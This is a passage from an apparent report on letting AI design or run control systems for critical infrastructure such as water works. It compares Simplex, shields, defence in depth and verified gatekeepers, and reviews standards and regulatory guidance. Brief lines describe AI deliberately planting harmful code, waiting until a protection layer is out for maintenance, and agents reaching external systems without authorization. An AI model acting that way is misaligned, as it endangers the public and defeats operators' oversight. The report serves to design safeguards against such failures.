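The operators had found that checking and applying the recommendations took too much effort, which is very close to what Gwern predicted. They wanted the savings with less work, and by 2018 Google had two years of experience with the advice. Google could remove the manual step without distrusting its operators or hiding anything from them.

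The benefit seems real, although the figures come from Google and measure energy rather than safety. The 40 per cent was a maximum and the 30 per cent an average, so they do not show whether direct control saved more energy than advice did. They also do not show how often the local checks rejected a dangerous command, which would be more relevant to a water works. Google kept several of the protections that would matter there, including fixed limits outside the AI and a conventional controller to fall back on.

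AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is much closer to mediated control. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. Google used it to improve the rule that assigns jobs to computers in its clusters. A computer can run out of memory while its processors are still idle, so a good rule chooses jobs that use up both together.

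AlphaEvolve found a short formula that did this better than the existing rule in simulations of past workloads. Google reported that the formula had been in service for over a year and had recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The developers chose it over a neural network trained for the same job partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. This is an example of Rivelli's argument in practice, and the running system contains no language model.

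The formula AlphaEvolve found for Google is weaker evidence about safety. A badly placed job wastes computing capacity, which the evaluator can measure directly. If the evaluator for a dosing program measured only the residual, AlphaEvolve's method would efficiently repeat the contact-time error. Google's gain came from applying one formula across a worldwide fleet, and a flaw in a controller deployed that way would spread across the fleet too.

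Speed may explain why the two systems ended up on different sides of the boundary. A cluster has to place jobs far too quickly to consult a language model about each one, so a short formula was the practical choice. Cooling equipment responds slowly, and five minutes is enough time to consult a model. If that is right, the pressure to put a model in the loop will be strongest in slow processes, such as the chlorine loop. Two cases from one company can't establish this, but as a precaution a utility could write down in advance who must approve a move from advice to direct control, and on what evidence.

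### Outages at Amazon and adoption in infrastructure

Amazon's recent outages show how hard it can be to decide whether AI caused a failure. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon also said that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. It nevertheless began requiring peer review for access to its live systems.

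The newspaper reported in March that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, and that a briefing note had mentioned AI-assisted changes as a factor. Amazon disputed this too, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, and Amazon has an interest in the answer because it sells the tool. Both accounts of the December outage are compatible with the same lesson for control design, that an AI tool with permission to change a live system is doing more than design, no matter who gave it that permission.

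Hardly anyone knows how common such arrangements are in critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. They also expect AI to gradually replace staff, leaving fewer people able to intervene or return to the old way of working. For mediated control, that would weaken both the approval of new designs and the manual fallback if a design fails.

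Lee (2026) similarly writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its operational systems. He runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in saying so. But researchers without that interest report a similar gap. *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a RAND Europe project with the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the observation that little is known about where and how British infrastructure uses AI. The uses it mentions in sectors such as energy and water include predicting maintenance needs, forecasting demand and supporting operational decisions. These are closer to advice than to control design, and Google also used AI for advice first.

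SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* reports that AI agents reached external systems without authorization in 2026. A design environment therefore needs enforced technical separation from the plant.

### The accidents that did not happen

Accident reports show how deterministic control logic fails but not how often, because they mostly cover the days when its design was wrong. Careful investigation cannot remove this bias. ENTSO-E's 49-member panel took ten months to explain one blackout, but nobody convenes a panel when a fixed voltage controller prevents a blackout. A reader of accident reports could therefore easily conclude that deterministic logic is more dangerous than the manual control it replaced.

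Company announcements report almost only successes. Google had good reason to publish a 30 per cent energy saving, but a firm that tried AI-designed control and gave it up would have little reason to announce that. Comparing these announcements with accident reports, which consist almost entirely of failures, would therefore be misleading.

Even an honest count of accidents would provide little evidence of safety at first. If engineers' controllers caused one serious accident in 2,000 site-years, equally dangerous AI-designed controllers would almost certainly cause none in their first 50 site-years. That record would be even weaker evidence if the AI-designed controllers shared a flaw.

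Near misses are more common than accidents and could fill part of the gap. Dr Marxsen's list included one, and plants in Spain had been disconnecting because of high voltage well before the blackout. ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation, so that they can correct faulty settings before those settings contribute to a cascade. A water utility could similarly record each time a protection layer or an operator overrides the dosing program, keeping separate counts for programs written by engineers and by AI. It would have to start before installing its first AI-written controller to have a baseline for comparison.

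## Layered safety architectures compared

Tests, proofs and human approval take place before a controller goes into service. Some dangerous designs will get past them, so engineers usually build plants so that one bad design cannot cause an accident by itself. Rivelli's four-part framework has operators monitor the AI-designed program in service, but it includes no separate equipment that can overrule the program. Four other architectures supply that equipment, and a utility could add any of them to an AI-designed controller.

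### Separate protection and defence in depth

Process plants pair the controller with a separate shutdown system that has its own sensors, logic and valves. Nuclear engineers extend the idea to five levels, each there in case the earlier ones fail, and call it defence in depth. Cautious design keeps faults rare, control systems correct deviations, safety systems handle foreseen accidents, further measures limit a severe accident, and emergency plans protect people nearby if radioactive material escapes. A water works has rough equivalents, from the dosing program and its shutdown system to stored water and boil-water notices.

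A separate shutdown system protects against unknown design errors in a chlorine dosing program because it responds only to the chlorine level in the water. If chlorine rises above the limit, it stops the pump, whether the cause is a reversed sign, a mistyped setpoint or code that an AI planted on purpose. Separation also reduces complexity, the reason given in the title of Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. Even if an AI made the dosing program ten times longer, the shutdown system would still only compare one reading with one limit.

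Layered protection works only if the layers don't share a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken belief about the plant. Even a software system and a hard-wired one, like the pair at Sizewell B, can take their limits from the same faulty safety analysis. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami was much higher than the designers had allowed for and flooded emergency generators and switchboards at several reactors at once. Spare generators did not help because most of them depended on the same assumption about tsunami height.

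Engineers also have to separate the tools they use to program control systems from those they use to program safety systems. In 2017, attackers reached a workstation at a Saudi petrochemical plant and loaded their own code onto the plant's safety controllers. An AI designer with access to such a workstation could change both the control logic and the safety logic in one session, by mistake or on purpose.

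### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

A shutdown system can only stop the process, which makes it unsuitable for a water plant that has to keep supplying water. The Simplex architecture instead hands control to a simpler program. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, presents Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

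*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but verified. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from altering the items, and does an easy check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final answer is always correct, however many errors the fast program contains.

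Nobody can check a pump command that directly, but a switch can check whether the simple controller could still keep the plant safe after the command has taken effect. Under Sha's rule, the switch rejects any command from the complex controller that might leave the simple controller unable to do so, and accepts the rest.

Suppose treated water at the works collects in a reservoir, which must always hold at least 500 cubic metres for hospitals and firefighting. In the evening peak, the town draws 2,400 cubic metres an hour for up to two hours, and the works can produce at most 2,000. An AI-designed program schedules production and tends to wait for cheap electricity. The simple controller runs the works at full output. Even then, the reservoir loses 400 cubic metres an hour, or 800 over a two-hour peak.

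The switch makes a decision every five minutes. At 17:00 the reservoir holds 1,600 cubic metres, and the AI-designed program proposes to stay idle for another five minutes:

- Idling would use 200 cubic metres and leave 1,400.
- If the simple controller then took over for a two-hour peak, the reservoir would fall to 600. That is above 500, so the switch allows the command.
- At 17:05 the program makes the same proposal. Idling would now leave 1,200, and the simple controller could not stop the reservoir from falling to 400. The switch rejects the command and hands over control.

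The reservoir is nearly three times as full as it needs to be when the switch acts. If the switch acted only at 600 cubic metres, the simple controller would still breach the limit 15 minutes later. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state that meets all the limits "admissible", and one from which the simple controller can keep meeting them "recoverable". In this peak, every volume above 500 cubic metres is admissible, but only those above 1,300 are recoverable. The paper describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to start at the edge of the recoverable range and add the most that the plant could change in one time step. Here that gives 1,300 + 200, or 1,500 cubic metres.

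Some systems make this switch much faster than a person could. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor noticed the dive in good time but could only radio him, shouting three times for him to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

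Simplex does not depend on who or what the complex controller is. It could be AI-written code, a live language model or a person (one of Sha's examples is a hospital patient who controls a morphine pump). Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the complex controller changes, which would suit an AI designer that revises its program every week. But they warn that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

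The simple controller and the switch must still be correct. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt them, that they run on time, and that they work correctly despite those faults. Running them on the same computer as the complex software can violate these requirements. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the safety controller leaves the plant unprotected.

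A wrong specification is a more serious problem. The simple controller could provably keep the reservoir full but fill it with under-disinfected water because of the contact-time error. The switch also needs an accurate model of the plant. If worn pumps deliver only 1,700 cubic metres an hour, the handover at 1,400 cubic metres comes too late, and the reservoir is empty two hours later.

Wide safety margins help with errors of this second kind, but they limit when the AI's design can be used. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), switching rules that engineers calculate in advance need little computation at runtime but become conservative when the underlying proof covers only a small region. The simple controller would then run the plant much of the time, and the utility would gain little from the AI's design.

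*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance and relies on checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Because the backup needs no advance verification, an AI could write it too. Safety would then depend entirely on the checker and its model of the plant, so the AI should not write those.

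The Boeing 777's design is more conservative. Its normal flight controller is complex, but its secondary one uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. A water utility already has something similar, the dosing program its engineers wrote before they had an AI designer. The two controllers are deliberately unequal, which matters because separately written programs often share errors. In the abstract of the 2001 article, Sha questions the common belief that diversity alone makes software robust.

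Simplex could limit a failure shared by all 200 works to a loss of performance. If a calendar error disables the AI-designed program everywhere, 200 simple controllers take over. That is far better than 200 failures, but a response that is safe at one site can be dangerous when many sites make it together, as the wind farms in South Australia showed. If running at full output takes an extra 500 kilowatts at each works, the power grid has to supply another 100 megawatts within minutes.

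### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex temporarily replaces the main controller, whereas control barrier functions and shields leave it in control and correct individual commands.

A control barrier function measures how far the plant is from the edge of a safe region, and limits how quickly a command may use up that distance. On an ordinary afternoon, the town draws 1,600 cubic metres an hour. An engineer could require the reservoir to lose water no faster, per hour, than the amount it holds above its 500 reserve:

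production − 1,600 ≥ −(volume − 500)

With 2,500 cubic metres in the reservoir, the AI-designed program can set any production rate. With 1,500, it must produce at least 600 cubic metres an hour, and with 700, at least 1,400. At 500, it must match the town's demand so that the level stops falling. If the program commands less than the minimum, the filter raises the command only to the minimum, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as keeping the actual command as close as possible to the desired one.

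The rule would fail in the evening peak. With 700 cubic metres left, it would require 2,200 cubic metres an hour, and the works can produce only 2,000. The engineer therefore has to choose a safe region in which some available command always satisfies the rule, which is as hard as working out where a Simplex switch should act.

A shield does the same job for rules about separate choices and sequences of events. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) describes one for a simulated four-legged robot that takes instructions in English. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates each instruction into a gait, a speed and a posture. The shield passes this action on or changes it to satisfy rules such as a speed limit on slippery ground. Software computes the shield in advance by looking for responses that obey the rules however the terrain, slope or wind changes at each step. This is possible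 because each reading and action has a limited number of values.

The researchers ran 480 scenarios of 1,000 steps for each way of giving instructions. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times under a human operator and 560 times when a language model planned the route. When the planner also received explanations of what it had done wrong, the number fell to 356. With the shield, the robots broke no rules in any of these cases.

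The experiment counted violations of the rules that the shield enforces, so a correctly built shield guarantees a count of zero. That result does not show that the rules were sufficient. In a test with strange instructions, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened about 7 per cent of the time and the robots moved about a third more slowly. The paper reports loss of stability only for the robots without a shield, so it is unclear whether a robot that obeyed every rule might still have fallen. It also gives the language model's average response time as 3.6 milliseconds, which is implausibly short for a model of that size, so the claim that the system can run in real time needs an independent check. Rodríguez and Sánchez have not yet tested the shield on a physical robot, where noisy sensors and coarse readings could undermine the guarantee.

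They considered computing the entire controller from rules but decided against it because the result would be too cautious, too simplified or too large. That objection is weak for a dosing loop, but it could apply to a national power grid. In that case, a shield around a complicated controller may be more realistic than a proof of the controller itself.

A wrong shield can be worse than no shield, because it overrides the controller even when the controller is right. Suppose an AI-designed program correctly accounts for contact time and raises the residual to 1.0 milligram per litre at peak flow. A human-written shield that caps the residual at 0.8 would repeatedly override the correct dose. MCAS on the 737 MAX also automatically counteracted the pilots' commands. A shield therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the controller it corrects.

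### The gatekeeper of "guaranteed safe AI"

The other three architectures need rules about what is safe, but they don't say where the rules should come from. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, try to make that part explicit. They want every AI system in a critical role to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
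- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

Verification of a control program usually covers its inputs and outputs. A world model can extend the proof to the program's physical effects. At the water works, the specification could require that all water leaving the contact tank has a high enough product of residual and contact time. The program that only holds the residual at 0.5 would then fail the proof. This is an advantage over the other architectures, but only if the world model includes the tank.

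The guarantee does not depend on how developers made the AI, so a neural network could run the plant directly. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest replacing neural networks with conventional software that an AI writes and a verifier checks. This is very close to mediated control, but it requires a proof.

Because the world model may be wrong, the proposal also includes protection at run time. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a more limited safety specification that relies on weaker assumptions. At the water works, a monitor might switch to the backup when the river becomes dirtier than the model allows.

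Critics could object that the real world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also want the guarantee to reflect uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proved property should hold for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For example, if ε is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the guarantee holds for a year with a probability of about 92 per cent. The reply is reasonable, but nobody can measure ε for unanticipated errors.

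Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, applied the idea to power grids a few weeks after the blackout in Spain and Portugal. He acknowledged that the guarantee holds only while the site is consistent with the mathematical model. One of his illustrative safety requirements was that voltage must never drop below a certain level, whereas the Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high. A real specification would surely have included both limits, but an upper limit would not have been enough by itself, since the Iberian rules already had one.

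### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build such gatekeepers in a £59 million programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed that AI help write the world models and proofs. Teams of people would audit the models, which would serve as the "root of trust". The programme aimed to safeguard an autonomous AI system in a critical setting, such as balancing an electricity grid, and eventually to have an organisation use such a system in practice.

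In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview dated 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the programme had changed direction because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop specialised ones, so ARIA stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. It also broadened its mathematical tools from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

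ARIA later also cancelled its planned second call for physical applications, although existing projects could finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, one reason was that the original plan had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director.

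In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis from May, Ammann (2026) adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She still lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications and describes systems in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. None of the stated reasons for the change is a technical failure of the approach. But the cancelled call might have produced evidence from infrastructure, so the case for gatekeepers there rests mostly on argument for now.

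Ammann also writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". With a gatekeeper, if machines can prove almost anything that is true of a model, the remaining errors are in the model and in what people asked the machines to prove. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might simulate peak flow and prompt reviewers to check whether 15 minutes of contact is enough. Without that prompt, a person has to think of the question, just as under mediated control.

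### Could a protected plant tolerate a model in the loop?

Independent protection may matter more than whether a model designs the controller or controls the plant itself, provided that the protection can contain any controller's mistakes. The earlier calculation gives this some support. If an AI designed the dosing program and both protection layers, the works would have 2.1 serious overdoses in 10,000 years. If people designed the layers independently, the works would be just as safe with a live model that caused overdoses 21 times as often as the AI-designed program, because the layers would stop more of them. Google likewise kept separate limits and a conventional controller to back up the AI that ran its cooling.

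But protection covers only the hazards that somebody foresaw. Suppose that 1 per cent of dangerous failures involve something no layer measures, such as contact time:

| Arrangement | Accidents per 10,000 years if the layers cover every hazard | If 1% of failures are outside every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Live model, independent layers | 2.1 | 23 |
| AI-designed program, AI-designed layers | 2.1 | 3.1 |
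| AI-designed program, independent layers | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The two arrangements that looked equally safe now differ by a factor of about seven. In an unforeseen hazard, the plant's safety depends entirely on how rarely the controller fails. These figures assume that a live model fails more often than a fixed program and that the same share of failures escapes the layers in both cases. A live model might have more unusual failures, because it can issue commands nobody expected. It might also detect a new problem that fixed code would miss. The experiments with models as live controllers tested neither possibility.

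Frequent failures also weaken protection. Engineers normally calculate a shutdown system's probability of failure on demand by assuming it faces no more than about one demand a year. If a live model triggers the system every week, that calculation no longer applies, and staff have a strong reason to bypass the system. A model with harmful aims could even wait until a protection layer was out of service for maintenance.

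The claim is most convincing for a plant that is safe when it stops, such as many chemical processes. It is weaker for a waterworks, and weaker still for a power grid, where a general shutdown is itself the catastrophe. A utility should start with independent protection, because that limits the damage from any controller. Keeping the model out of the control loop is still worthwhile for hazards that nobody has listed.

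### The architectures side by side

| Architecture | Who designs each layer | What happens when the design is wrong | Does safety depend on a person noticing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI design plus human approval | AI writes the controller; people write the specification and approve the result | The program repeats the error at every site until somebody corrects it | Yes, before deployment |
| Separate protection and defence in depth | Different teams should design the controller and the protection | Protection stops the process if it measures the resulting hazard | Not for foreseen hazards, unless a layer is an alarm |
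| Simplex | Anyone can design the complex controller; trusted engineers design the simple one and the switch | The simple controller takes over; an error in it or in the switch can still cause an accident | Not during operation, if the model of the plant is right |
| Shields and barrier functions | Anyone can design the controller; people write the rules, and software may compute the shield | The shield corrects commands that break a rule; a wrong rule can override a correct command | Not during operation, but people must notice missing rules |
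| Gatekeeper | AI can help with every part; people audit the world model and specification | The proof fails, or a monitor hands over to a backup; neither need happen if the world model omits the hazard | Yes, when people audit the model and specification |

These architectures can be combined, and at a water works this need not be expensive. The AI could write the dosing program, while the engineers' old program serves as the simple controller. People who have not seen the AI's design could set the limits for a separate shutdown system. The contact-time error would still get through if both programs and the shutdown system used only the residual. Regular tests of the finished water for bacteria could reveal the problem even if no one had foreseen its cause, but a standard culture takes about a day, and by then customers have drunk the water.

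## What standards and public agencies require of AI used in design

Standards committees and public agencies have started to write rules for AI in industrial plants. Their documents record expert judgement rather than measured failure rates for AI-designed controllers, but they determine which duties still apply when a utility uses AI to design a plant's controller instead of controlling the plant directly.

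### Tools that can put errors into a safety system

Engineers relied on imperfect software tools, such as compilers, long before language models existed. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 therefore classifies offline tools, which engineers use before a system goes into service, by what the tools' errors could do. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from the testing company UL Solutions, describes three classes. The last column applies them to the water works:

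| Class | Effect of the tool's errors | Example from the slides | What a language model might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot reach the executable code | Text editor; requirements tool that generates no code | Draft the specification |
| T2 | Can hide a defect but not create one | Test generator; static analysis tool | Write tests or review code |
| T3 | Can put a defect into the executable code | Optimising compiler | Write the shutdown program |

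An AI tool that writes the shutdown program belongs in T3, the strictest tool class. Its users need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and they must qualify each new version.

The lightest class, T1, is more worrying because its tools need no qualification and no risk analysis. EL-Sayed objects that their errors can still affect safety. A model that only drafts requirements would probably count as T1, yet it could introduce the contact-time error by drafting a requirement for only a steady residual. In HSE's sample of 34 control failures, 15 began in the specification. An assessor could argue that the model belongs in T3 because a bad requirement reaches the code indirectly, but the example of a requirements tool suggests T1.

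IEC 61508 also covers only safety-related systems, which include the separate shutdown system but usually not an ordinary dosing controller. A utility could therefore let a model write the dosing program without classifying the model, but it could not then claim in its safety calculations that the new controller fails a tenth as often as the old one.

Equipment makers leave part of this work to their customers. Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing*, from its controller safety manual, explains that the company's programming software is certified under the tool clause of IEC 61508. Customers who use any other tool must justify it themselves. If an engineer pastes code from an AI model into Rockwell's software, the certificate does not cover the model.

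Aviation has a more detailed system for qualifying software tools. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify tools at five levels. Level 1, the strictest, applies to tools that could insert an error into the most critical flight software, while levels 4 and 5 apply to tools that could only fail to detect an error. Qualification aims to give at least as much confidence as the process that the tool replaces, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, recognises both documents in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

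An aircraft manufacturer could therefore use an unqualified model to write code, as long as it verified that code as fully as code written by a person. The same approach would suit mediated control, since Rivelli relies on testing and proof anyway. But the savings would be limited, because the model reduces only the cost of writing the code, and verifying safety-critical software often costs more than writing it.

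### Why language models are hard to qualify

Testers qualify a compiler by checking its output against the programming language's definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of the correct response to "write a safe dosing program". Testers could score a model on thousands of design tasks, but the average score would not show that the model conforms to a specification.

Frequent new versions also make language models harder to qualify. Engineers can qualify a tool partly on its history of successful use, and a compiler may stay in service for many years. Developers of language models often release several versions a year, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. A utility could avoid this problem by keeping one model unchanged on its own computers, but it would miss later improvements.

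A model's outputs also vary, so one that wrote a good shutdown program during its qualification test may write a bad one from the same prompt the next day. Removing the randomness would help only partly, because a small change in the prompt's wording can still produce a different program, as it did in the vehicle experiments with GPT-4o.

These are reasons not to trust the tool, and they matter much less if engineers choose one program, keep it fixed and verify that program thoroughly. The planned third edition of IEC 61508, as EL-Sayed described it in 2024, moves in this direction. It would set the confidence a tool needs according to how users could detect its errors. For a code generator and the most critical safety functions, the required levels are:

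- Level 1 of 4, if users detect the errors directly in the tool's input or output.
- Level 3, if they detect them only in something derived from it, such as the behaviour of the compiled program.
- Level 4, if they have neither check.

Level 4 requires evidence about the tool's own specification, architecture and module tests, which no developer of a language model could supply in the usual form. So a utility would have to show that its reviewers can find the model's errors. It could plausibly show this for a reversed sign in the feedback term, but not for the contact-time error if the reviewers compare the program with the same faulty specification. One tool can therefore make some errors that would justify level 1 and others that would require level 4.

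### Usage levels for AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report that deals with AI in functional safety directly. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that established safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It then offers an example of a classification scheme, which begins with how engineers use the AI:

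| Usage level | Where engineers use the AI |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | In the safety-related system itself |
| B1, B2 | Only during the development of that system, for instance as an offline support tool |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The number indicates whether automated decision-making is possible (1) or not (2). A model that writes a shutdown program seems to fall under B1, because the finished program stops the pump without human approval. If the model writes only the dosing program, C looks closer. The report's example of C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and the quality of the dosing program affects how often that happens.

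The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods. The committee knew of no methods that would sufficiently reduce the risk of Class III technology.

Using AI for design instead of operation moves it from level A to level B, but does not exempt it from requirements. The additional requirements for Class II technology can differ between levels, so a design tool might face easier ones. Class III technology has no known route to acceptance at level A, B or C. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III than in Class I. If an assessor put a language model in Class III, it would have no known route to acceptance, either as the author of a shutdown program or as the shutdown system itself.

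Supporters of mediated control could reply that the assessor should classify the finished program, which engineers can review under existing standards like any other code. This argument is strong when the program is short, but the scheme does not settle the question. Classifying the finished program would make level B almost redundant for AI that writes ordinary code, and the committee presumably created that level because it thought the origin of a design mattered.

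A technical report of this kind informs engineers but does not bind them. This one covers only safety functions, such as automatic shutdown, not inherently safer design. For example, it provides no method for handling a model's proposal to enlarge a contact tank so that water stays in it long enough even at peak demand.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should be firmer, because its first part consists of requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions within the standard's scope. The 2024 report's scope mentioned only design and development. Including verification matters because a utility may want one model to both write a program and check it. The standard has been slow to arrive. According to ISO/IEC, the first part was registered as a project in May 2024, and the comment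 period on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have the most specific rules for design tools. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out the shared positions of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries. The regulators include Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attends the task force's meetings and republishes the document as a technical reference, most recently the 2022 revision, but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

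The task force believes its positions apply to AI, including machine learning. Its chapter on tools covers anything developers use to produce safety software, though it does not discuss language models as designers. A model that turns a written specification into code would be a "transformation tool", like a compiler or code generator.

Developers need a special justification to use such a tool's output in a reactor's safety system without further review. They have to show that the tool accepts only input with valid syntax and preserves the meaning of that input throughout. A compiler can reject a program with a missing bracket, but a language model accepts almost any English sentence, even an ambiguous one, and nobody can prove that it has kept the intended meaning. So in practice, people would have to review everything the model wrote. The task force warns that checking a tool's output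 by hand is difficult and adds its own uncertainty.

Several other positions address weaknesses of mediated control:

- Faults that a tool introduces may lead to common-cause failures. The 200 water works with one AI-written program are an example.
- If the safety case depends on a tool, developers must analyse how a new version of that tool affects it.
- Users must understand the tool's built-in assumptions and limits well enough to justify using it.
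- Independent assessors should, where practicable, use different tools from the developers. Asking the same model to review its own program would not normally satisfy this.
- The plant's operator must keep knowledge of the system's design available throughout its life.

The last of these could be hard to meet if no person wrote the code. Engineers may be able to ask the model to explain its design, but its developer may withdraw the model while the controller remains in service for decades. The operator's own staff would need to understand the program before that happens.

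Together, these positions would allow AI to draft designs, but only if people check the drafts completely. They apply in full only to safety systems, such as the one that shuts down the reactor. For less critical systems, regulators can relax some of the tool rules, including the one on unreviewed output, if the operator justifies the exception. Like IEC 61508, nuclear regulators thus focus on the protection layers rather than the ordinary controller. This focus makes sense if the layers are independent of the controller, but less sense if one model designs both.

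### The joint guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued guidance that applies to infrastructure generally. They warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may be unreliable and may invent false information.

Whether this covers a model that only writes control logic depends on what counts as making a safety decision. On a narrow reading, the decision is to stop the pump while the plant is running, and under mediated control a fixed program makes it. On a broader reading, whoever chooses the chlorine level at which the pump stops makes the decision. The broader reading is more convincing from an engineering point of view, because the program only carries out that choice. But people must approve the limit before anyone installs it, so a utility could say that the model proposed it and people decided.

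Other parts of the guidance seem to be written mainly for AI in operation. It defines an AI-enabled system as one with at least one AI component. A plant that runs an AI-written program on an ordinary PLC has no AI component, so most of the advice on monitoring AI would not apply to it. The guidance comes closer to design when it predicts devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control". It advises operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose their AI features and that specify when operators can switch those features off. It also advises limiting active control by AI unless a person is in the loop.

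CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also recommend setting performance thresholds below which a plant switches to a non-AI system. But AI may have designed that non-AI system. If the same model produced both a water works' main control system and its conventional backup, the backup would count as non-AI because it contains no model, yet both could ignore disinfectant contact time. A utility that wants an independent fallback should therefore check who or what designed it, as well as what it runs on.

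The guidance lists logic diagrams, safety information and sequences of operation among the data most valuable to attackers, and advises against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. This creates a risk at the design stage, because an AI designer needs much of this information. A utility that uses a commercial model over the internet might keep the model out of its control loop but still send the plans of all 200 works to another company.

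The agencies' guidance is voluntary. Its main recommendations include adopting AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the guidance, is law. Apart from outright bans, its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other things. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its help desk for the Act, explains that Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. One example is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

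According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission's draft guidelines recognise two kinds of safety component. The first is meant to prevent or reduce danger. The second has a different purpose, but its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

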